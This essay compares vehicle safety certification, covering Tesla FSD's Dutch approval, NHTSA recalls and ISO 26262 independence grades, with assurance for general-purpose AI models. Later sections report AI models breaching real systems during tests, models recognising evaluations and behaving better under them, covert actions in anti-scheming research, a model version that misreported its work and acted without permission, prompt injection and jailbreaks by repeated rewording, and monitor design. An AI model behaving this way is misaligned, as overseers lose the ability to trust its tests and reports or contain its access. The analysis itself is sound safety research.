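American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, and none sets out how a driver assistance system must behave in traffic. Tesla's certificate therefore covers very little of what FSD does. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, can act if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

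NHTSA also tests cars to inform buyers. It announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* that a 2026 Model Y had passed its new pass/fail tests of driver assistance. A car that fails these tests can still go on sale.

The agency's investigations have led to large recalls. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could break traffic rules at intersections. That December it recalled more than two million to strengthen the warnings that Autopilot, its simpler system, gives inattentive drivers. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation. Four months after the recall, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked, as it later did with Waymo's remedy for school buses.

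Two more investigations of FSD were open in June 2026, according to a letter that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, sent to European ministers. One concerns cars that run red lights, and the other whether the system warns the driver when its cameras cannot see well.

Self-certification also leaves room for dispute about the written standards. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reported that in September 2026 NHTSA began to examine how Tesla could certify that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. The agency was also considering investigating about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis over speeding in school zones, after videos appeared on social media.

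This system gives the authority evidence from ordinary drivers on ordinary roads, which no test before sale can match. But the public is exposed to a defect while the agency collects that evidence. NHTSA opened its Autopilot inquiry more than two years before the 2023 recall.

### The Dutch approval

European authorities check a design before the maker may sell it. Tesla took its system to the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, which approved it on 10 April 2026. UN Regulation 171 governs systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, but Tesla's system does not fully comply with it. The RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the applicant must show that its system is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require. Until the EU's member states vote, such an approval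 is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it and in any others that choose to recognize it.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the evidence in outline:

| Evidence | Amount | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The RDW's own tests on tracks and public roads | More than 1,000 runs in more than 3,000 hours | The RDW has not published the results |
| Data from test vehicles with FSD in Europe | 1.8 million km | Small, and test drivers may be more alert than customers |
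| Data from recent Teslas without FSD, for comparison | Not stated | The drivers and roads may differ |
| Dutch driving after approval, by June 2026 | About 24 million km in nearly 40,000 cars | The RDW reports no "relevant" incidents but does not define the word |

The RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data, and its own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that the approval involved more than 400 compliance requirements. That is much more outside checking than FSD received in the United States before sale. But almost all of what the RDW checked was product evidence. Its explanation covers driving tests and statistics, but not how Tesla chose its training data or trained its networks, both of which EASA would ask an aviation applicant to show.

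The distances are also too short to show much about serious crashes. By the 3/n rule, driving 1.8 million km without a given type of event shows only that it happens less than about once in 600,000 km. Dutch roads have very roughly 4.5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers, so 24 million km of average driving would produce about 0.1 deaths. A system three times as dangerous would still have about a 72% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

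Tesla's European study therefore used indirect signs of danger, such as hard braking, sharp turns and honking. According to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, seven road safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters said that the sample was small and that such data do not prove that FSD prevents crashes or deaths. Indirect measures, such as UL 4600's leading indicators, are reasonable when crashes are rare, but somebody has to show that they predict crashes. For example, smooth braking could lead a driver who is supposed to supervise the car to look away from the road.

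In April, the RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it said the system was "at least as safe", which is easier to defend and closer to the legal test. Both times the RDW based its claim on a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, so the case for the learned component depends heavily on something outside that component.

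### What passed between Tesla and the RDW

The RDW's dealings with Tesla help show how thoroughly it read the company's evidence. According to Automotive World's *Tesla mired in year-long regulatory processes in EU FSD push*, Tesla spent about $30,000 to bring RDW staff to its engineering headquarters in California and told them that approval was "mission critical for our leadership".

UA.News relays a Reuters investigation based on correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. In April 2025, Tesla called the RDW's bill of €365,000 for five months of work too high and said it would not pay until it saw each employee's hours. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could adjust or reduce its effort. Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present, and the RDW proposed watching part of the testing remotely.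 When Tesla objected to a meeting about software updates, an RDW representative replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details.

The RDW told Reuters that its contacts with manufacturers do not affect its independence or thoroughness. Some of this contact is ordinary, because any applicant questions a large bill and an authority has to visit the engineers somewhere. Updates are more serious because new weights can change how the car behaves everywhere, and approval of every update is the main protection European drivers have that American drivers don't.

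Tesla also gave Swedish and Dutch regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers had already criticized as misleading marketing, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The RDW says it compared European data with European data, so these statistics may have had little influence on its decision.

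### Who objected

Regulators in other countries had doubts from the start. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) described emails in which some questioned the technology and its claimed benefits. Several kinds of objections have followed.

Drivers could set a Tesla to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the function, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). France raised similar concerns.

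**The name.** Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the driver remains responsible.

**Behavior on the road.** The Danish motoring association FDM reported a serious error when it assessed the system, but the Danish authority approved the system anyway (ETSC 2026). Dagens PS reports that the system had trouble with speed limits and signs in tests in Belgium and Denmark, and that one car drove onto a bicycle path in Copenhagen.

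The RDW withholds its test data because they contain Tesla's trade secrets. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the ETSC complained that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in European cities based on one national approval. It also pointed out that Europe lacks investigative powers like NHTSA's.

Tesla gave way on the first two. According to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and asked the RDW to approve a 10% speed margin, which the authority did in November. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car can now do 55 instead of 75. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that the margin returns to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers are warned earlier.

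All these changes are written rules around the neural networks, and regulators could read the rules, dispute them and have them changed. No such rule would stop the car from misreading a sign. Fixing that would take retraining and new tests, as with Waymo's school buses.

By early December, twelve EU states had recognized the Dutch approval, according to Jakobi, with Italy the latest. Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported Finland's decision in November. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. The agenda for 15 December lists a "possible vote", and the European Commission is preparing a draft decision, although it says everyone involved thinks further technical changes are necessary.

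Germany has said it will support approval. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has said it will not authorize the system as it stands. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that France has been testing two of the cars itself since September to check the Dutch and Tesla data. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so if both voted no, nearly every other state would have to vote yes. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it lapse too.

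This review by other authorities led to changes that the RDW's review had not. The RDW had approved the 50% margin in April. But the other states mostly reviewed evidence from Tesla and the RDW, and France is one of the few known to have collected its own.

### Rules for cars that drive themselves

None of this covers driverless cars, for which lawmakers have written separate rules.

| Rules | Permission before use | Safety case | Audit of the maker's safety management |
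|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval | A "safety concept", which the authority assesses | Yes |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Type approval, in countries that use it | Yes | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorization by the government | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
| US federal law today | None beyond self-certification | No | No |
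| NHTSA's AV STEP proposal of January 2025 | None, since joining would be voluntary | Yes, with an independent assessment | Yes, with an independent assessment |

According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU regulation sets criteria for checking whether a maker's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its simulations are good enough, and specifies what the maker must report about vehicles in service. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that approval of fully automated vehicles fell under the EU's rules for small series, which limit how many of each type a maker can register in a year.

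A UN working party agreed on its draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft's method most resembles that of UL 4600, since the maker has to argue that its system is safe and then report on how it performs on the road. Under the draft, an authority also reads the maker's argument, which UL 4600 does not provide for.

The British law requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons. It makes a company responsible for how the car drives and makes it a crime to give false or incomplete safety information. That offence would cover conduct like Cruise's first crash reports. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, had recommended a safety case. The government plans to have the full system working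 in the second half of 2027.

A US House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would require developers to keep a safety case but would leave self-certification in place. NHTSA could ask to read the safety case after a crash, which is more than it can do now, but no official would have to read it before the cars went on sale.

### Degrees of independence

Companies also arrange checks of their own, and ISO 26262 grades how far the checker must be from the developer.

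| Grade | Who may do the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is recommended, and if done, a different person does it |
| I1 | A different person must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent in management, resources and authority over the product's release |

The final safety assessment requires I3 at ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, and I2 at ASIL C. At ASIL B, the standard only recommends the assessment. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 whatever rating the analysis gives, because a mistakenly low rating would otherwise reduce the scrutiny that the rating receives, a risk that MCAS illustrates.

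Even I3 allows the assessor to be an employee of the same company. An outside assessor is further from the project's managers, but they still pay for the assessment. An authority also charges the company it checks, as the RDW charged Tesla. A carmaker can also choose which European authority to approach, so a strict one may lose work to a lenient one.

The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from other industries. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random subset of the factories, they assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,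 so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the payment.

Competition between checkers seems to matter too. Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined some 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. European carmakers could also choose who checked their cars when Volkswagen sold diesels with software that recognized an emissions test. National authorities approved those cars. In 2014, researchers in the United States measured their emissions on the road and found that they didn't match the test results. In response, the EU's 2018 regulation, which contains Article 39, let the Commission test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

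There seems to be no comparable experiment on software safety assessors, and the lesson may carry over only in part. Someone else can repeat a pollution measurement, but assessing a safety case requires understanding the product. The people who understand it best usually work for the maker, which is the argument for delegating the work to them.

Repeated measurement does carry over to learned components, because an authority can test one without knowing how it works. It is most useful when the maker cannot predict the test. A maker that knows the route can drive it beforehand and, with a neural network, add images of it to the training data. According to UA.News, Tesla asked the RDW for advance notice of specific tests and for the names of the safety drivers, and the RDW agreed.

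## General-purpose AI: which parts of these methods carry over

An authority can test a learned component without knowing how it works, but it has to know what counts as a right answer. A runway detector should find runways, and a cruise adviser should name an altitude close to the old algorithm's. A general-purpose model has no single task like these. The language models behind products like ChatGPT learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. People use them to summarize contracts, write software, discuss symptoms or, when the model can operate other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer.

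The methods of aviation and the car industry fit fairly well when a company seeks approval for a system that uses a general-purpose AI model for one fixed job, but much less well when it wants to release the model for whatever its users think of.

### A language model with one job

According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03, the EASA concept paper of June 2026, explicitly covers large language models, but only as parts of systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". An applicant may use an off-the-shelf language model, trained by another company for general purposes, but only under "strict criticality limits" and after careful evaluation of its performance.

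mefby's post does not say which assurance levels those limits allow. EASA's announcement of the paper names reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the additions, but not language models. Issue 02 gives a hint, since EASA would at first accept unsupervised learning only at Level D. Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, so a limit at or near Level D would be consistent.

A low limit is reasonable because an applicant who buys a language model cannot meet several requirements of learning assurance. The applicant cannot show where the training text came from, repeat the training, or produce plans written before training began. The developer may have the records but usually treats them as trade secrets. The applicant therefore lacks most of the process evidence as well as the design evidence, and has to rely on tests of the finished product.

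Those tests can be quite good for one narrow job. Suppose an airline wants a language model to read the defect reports that pilots type after a flight, assign each one of 200 fault codes, and show the code to a technician. The airline collects 3,000 reports written after the model's training ended, so the model cannot have been trained on them, and technicians label them. If the model never files a brake defect under cabin equipment in this set, the 3/n rule puts the rate of that mistake below one report in a thousand.

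There is much less evidence for each individual code. If the 3,000 reports were spread evenly, each code would have 15. Even with all 15 correct, the error rate for that code could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The airline would need more reports for the codes that matter most.

Ordinary software around the model, which reviewers can read, can limit the damage from a wrong answer. It can reject any output that is not one of the 200 codes and keep the airline's old keyword search running beside the model. Checking the output also helps with a weakness peculiar to language models, which may treat text in their input as an instruction. A report containing the sentence "classify everything below as routine" might change the answer, but the worst result would be a wrong code.

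The approval then covers only that function. If the airline later wanted the same model to draft repair instructions, it would need new requirements, new tests and probably a higher assurance level. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes the same restriction in a method for the US Department of Defense. Its top claim for any system begins "While operating within its defined scope", and the claim holds only as long as somebody keeps checking the system in service. In September 2026, EASA suggested questions to Asia-Pacific authorities, including "What should the system not be used for?" The airline can answer that question, but a company that offers a model to the public can answer only part of it.

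### Ten elements, two kinds of approval

The table lists the elements that recur in the aviation and car methods. The middle column applies them to a job like the airline's, and the last to a model released for open use.

| Element | One bounded function | Open use |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions of use | Carries over | Mostly lost, since users choose the conditions |
| Requirements | Carries over | Prohibitions only |
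| Criticality grade | Follows from the worst failure of the function | Has to follow from what the model can do |
| Representative data | Possible for the test set, not for the training text | Lost |
| Frozen model | Carries over if the buyer controls the version | Holds only until the next release |
| Independent test set | Carries over with fresh data | Weakened, because a model may recognize a test |
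| Qualified tools | Carries over | Harder, because models now help to train models |
| Deployed version equal to the tested one | Carries over | Has to include the safeguards around the model |
| Field indicators | Carries over | Carries over best |
| Outside assessor | Carries over | Carries over, but needs access that few outsiders have |

### Limits on access in place of limits on use

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on somebody else's model, such as the supplier of the airline's system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan also tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context". They work at the University of York, where Hawkins and his colleagues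 developed AMLAS, and want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

A car's context is a set of roads and weather conditions. The developer of an open model can instead describe who has access, through what channel and with which safeguards, and this description is the most plausible substitute for an operational design domain (ODD). *Safety cases for frontier AI* distinguishes between publishing the model's weights, after which anyone can run it, and giving access through the developer's own servers.

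OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now works this way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments ("sandboxes"), internal use by employees, and release to others. At each stage the company judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

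A road-sign detector does not cause the rain that takes a car outside its ODD, but an AI agent, a model that acts through other programs, can get past a limit on its access through its own actions. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In both cases, the limits that the developers had assumed on what the model could reach did not hold. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

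### Prohibitions in place of requirements

Aviation requirements start from hazards, and that step carries over to general-purpose AI. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Risks like these can serve as the starting hazards, as a cargo fire does in an aircraft's hazard assessment.

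"The model must not help anyone build a biological weapon" is a fair requirement but hard to apply, because an answer about growing bacteria may serve a vaccine student as well as a terrorist. Of the three Overarching Properties that the FAA has backed, intent is nearly impossible to write down for an open model, because nobody can define the desired answer to every question. The assurance argument must then depend almost entirely on innocuity, the absence of unacceptable effects from anything the requirements do not call for, even though innocuity was already the hardest of the three to show for a neural network.

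The criticality grade also changes, because the worst effect of an open model depends on what it can do, not on a failure in one function. Developers therefore set capability thresholds and ask for stronger safeguards above each one. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the thresholds.

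They suggested basing the limits on perplexity in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. If a model gives the three words that come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.01, its cube root is about 0.215, and the perplexity is 1/0.215, or about 4.6.

The scale has serious weaknesses as a grade of risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the published values because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity also has no direct link to harm. An engineer can dispute a "major" rating for an unwanted nose-down command by arguing about what would happen to the aircraft, but a skeptic has no comparable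 way to dispute a perplexity of 4.6.

### Data when the user may be an attacker

The statistical margins for Daedalean's detectors are valid only if test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in service. A developer with many users can estimate what people ask today, but people will use a more capable model in new ways, and some will look for inputs that make it fail.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden question. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who uses software to submit 10,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. Sampling normal use would not reveal that risk.

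Developers therefore replace representative data with red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Aviation has a minor counterpart in the robustness tests of EASA's LM-13, which include inputs that an adversary might design, but for an open model red teaming becomes the main test. Its result depends on the testers' skill and time, and no formula converts "nobody succeeded in six weeks" into a failure rate.

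Fresh, independent test sets are still worth having, but they can miss entire kinds of behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that none of the existing tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The older tests had been too short for a persistent model's failures to appear, much as a detector's test images may contain no reflective blankets.

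### When a model recognizes the test

All the product evidence discussed so far assumes that a component behaves in use as it does under test, an assumption so natural that the aviation standards hardly mention it. A runway detector computes the same output from the same image whether or not an FAA researcher is on board. A language model may behave differently under test, because the text it receives often reveals the test, for instance through an implausible company name or a temptation that is too convenient. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. The term concerns outputs and does not imply that the model is conscious.

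In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

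OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that a model's ability to recognize tests can change how it behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from the user or secretly sabotaging a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the reduction after training came from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

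A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognizes, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If the measured rate is m, the rate in situations that it does not take for tests is

p = m / (1 − a).

| Share of tests recognized | Rate elsewhere, if the tests show 0.4% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

In the last row, the training would have improved only the test results. That is an extreme case, and the 13% measured before training may also have been too low for the same reason. But nobody knows which row applies. A model's written reasoning can reveal some cases where it recognizes a test, but the model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around m but leave a as uncertain as before.

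Volkswagen's diesel software also detected when it was being tested and behaved better during the test. Engineers had written that function on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can develop the same behavior through training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no code to search for it.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress when they do so too often (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*). They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide what the monitors look for. Such a threshold is useful, but it covers only the recognition that researchers can detect.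 Researchers might instead look for the recognition inside the network and suppress it, but there may be no single process to suppress. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page summarizes a study in which reasoning about monitoring and reward seemed to draw on "several overlapping processes, not a single mechanism".

The more promising approach is to compare behavior in tests with behavior in use, which OpenAI has also begun to study. For example, a developer could count how often agents exceed their permissions in tests and in real tasks of the same type. A large gap would show that the tests do not predict behavior in use, whatever the reason.

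### A model that will not hold still

The FAA starts with learned systems, which stop changing before they enter service. Most language models meet that definition because their developers fix the weights at release. The difficulty is that each version stays in service only briefly.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the newer version was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The episode suggests that tests before release can catch a bad version, and that evidence about one version cannot simply be carried over to the next, even when the version number changes only slightly.

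Aviation has the same rule for new weights, but for general-purpose models a written duty to review and update safety reports is replacing it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need an update. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if a new integration raises the risk. The second condition matters because an integration can let a model that could only write text send email, without any change to its weights.

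For this reason, the comparison between the tested and the deployed version has to cover more than the network. The deployed form of a language model includes its rounded weights, the company's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the programs it is allowed to use. Valot and colleagues could check their weight estimator bit for bit, but a language model's answers usually involve random choices, so engineers would have to compare probabilities instead of single outputs. OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage. A developer who did that and recorded every setting would have a fair equivalent of EASA's implementation objectives.

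Tool qualification is harder to adapt. OpenAI suggests that AI agents help clean training data, alongside manual review and quality checks, and automated graders determine which outputs are rewarded in training. In aviation, developers would have to qualify such tools or verify their output, but nobody can read millions of graded outputs. People can check a random sample to estimate the grader's error rate, but the sample could miss a rare, systematic mistake.

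Configuration management from aviation would help here without any change, because it works the same way for a faulty model as for a faulty camera. For example, OpenAI proposes that developers should be able to identify every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as data it generated or outputs it graded, so that they can undo the effects (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

### Plenty of field data

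Safety performance indicators, which tie a measurement from service to a claim in the safety case, may be the easiest element to transfer. They need a claim, a threshold and a count of events, and none of these depends on being able to read the system's logic. Language models can also accumulate events faster than robotaxis. Suppose a developer's agents perform a million tasks a day, and the developer claims that they act beyond what the user authorized in at most one task in 10,000. It would expect up to 100 such events a day, give or take about 10 by chance. A rise to 150 would stand out after one day, whereas a robotaxi company may have to wait months for a dozen events.

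OpenAI's September guidelines describe the components of such a loop. They call for live monitoring that misses few misaligned actions, alerts that reach a person on call, and records that nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning during training, but a developer could apply the same measures after release.

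Counting events still has limits. If the monitor catches only 60% of violations, the true number is two-thirds higher than the count, and the violations it misses may be the best concealed. Some harms happen where the developer cannot see them, as when someone uses an answer in a laboratory months later. A developer that publishes its model's weights gets no automatic record of use. For the worst risks, an indicator based on past events would come too late, since the first event could be the catastrophe.

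### Who reads the evidence

In the EU, the outside reader is an authority, but companies do not need its review to sell a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, which are a few of the most advanced (Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*). Companies that sign it commit to write a safety framework, identify systemic risks and describe how they could arise (UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*), and to report on each model. The chapter also provides for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

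Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of signing the code of practice. UGGC Avocats, a law firm, writes that adherence should bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, while a Mondaq article says that following the code alone does not guarantee compliance. The Act's wording supports the Mondaq article, because providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonized European standard brings a formal presumption. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

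The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This approach resembles American car regulation, except that the EU requires the maker to document its reasoning in advance.

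The code also covers independence within the company. Its eighth commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, compares this commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. It finds that the allocation of the four roles is the part that most needs clarification. ISO 26262 is more specific about independence, since it states how independent a checker must be from the project's managers at each integrity level.

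OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) proposes that several senior managers review the safety case before a reinforcement learning run, including the head of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each would be able to veto the run. The managers who run the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. ISO 26262's highest grade of independence requires a checker independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. A head of safety could meet that condition, and the veto would go beyond it. But all the reviewers work for the company, and the managers responsible for the training have an interest in finishing it.

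The company calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it said that it had introduced safety cases, that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and that a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them. thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. He would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, and he doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing known risks, an objection that also applies to the prompts in UL 4600.

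Outside reviewers have less legal backing in the United States. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Illinois lawmakers included an audit requirement in SB 315. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, with legal protection for developers who passed. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 resembles delegated certification, and AB 1405 responds to the need for oversight of certifiers, which the failures of Boeing's delegated unit exposed.

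The developers prefer standards to permits. OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September 2026 but said that it did not intend them as licensing, mandatory testing before release or model approval (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026)). In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. Aviation manufacturers likewise wrote much of DO-178C, but in aviation an authority then decides whether an applicant has met the standard.

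An auditor's conclusion also depends on how much the company lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Aviation's similarly named levels, such as Level A, describe how much harm a failure could do, whereas these describe how much confidence an audit deserves. A regulator would need both scales and a rule for which audit level a given capability requires, but no such rule is generally accepted.

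### The arguments on each side

The argument for carrying these methods over to general-purpose AI is that many of them never depended on readable code. A developer can record where data came from, write down its targets before training, keep every version under control, require more work where the potential harm is greater, and count failures in service. DO-178C requires such records for readable programs, and they are more useful for models that people cannot read. Kapusta and colleagues similarly argue that existing safety and risk management standards apply to AI systems but that developers often ignore them.

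The strongest objection to carrying these methods over is that they assume a bounded use. Test results, representative data and criticality grades all refer to a stated function, and a general-purpose model needs a less well-supported substitute for each. Defenders can answer that open use is a matter of degree, and that a company could block the most dangerous uses with filters and restricted accounts, then argue that the remaining uses are safe. That argument depends on the filters withstanding attackers, who can try to get past them thousands of times.

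The pace of releases is another obstacle. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year to agree on evidence for a small network at Level D, while thezvi counts less than a month between GPT-6 Astra and the planned arrival of its successor. Reviewers can reuse their methods, but not their results, from one release to the next. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause for safety work, but it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Shared rules would remove part of that disadvantage, which is a practical argument for adopting them.

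General-purpose models also lack a service history. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's track record assumes that the next product resembles earlier ones. If each generation of models can do things that the previous one could not, the count of past successes resets to zero, and the formula gives the next model a one-in-two chance of success.

Developers can build some operating history through staged release. OpenAI, for example, gave its long-running model to a limited group of employees and found failures that its tests had missed. Staged release is a sensible substitute for the shadow operations that mefby describes in aviation, but it works best for finding accidental failures, because employees doing their normal work do not behave like outsiders trying to misuse the model.
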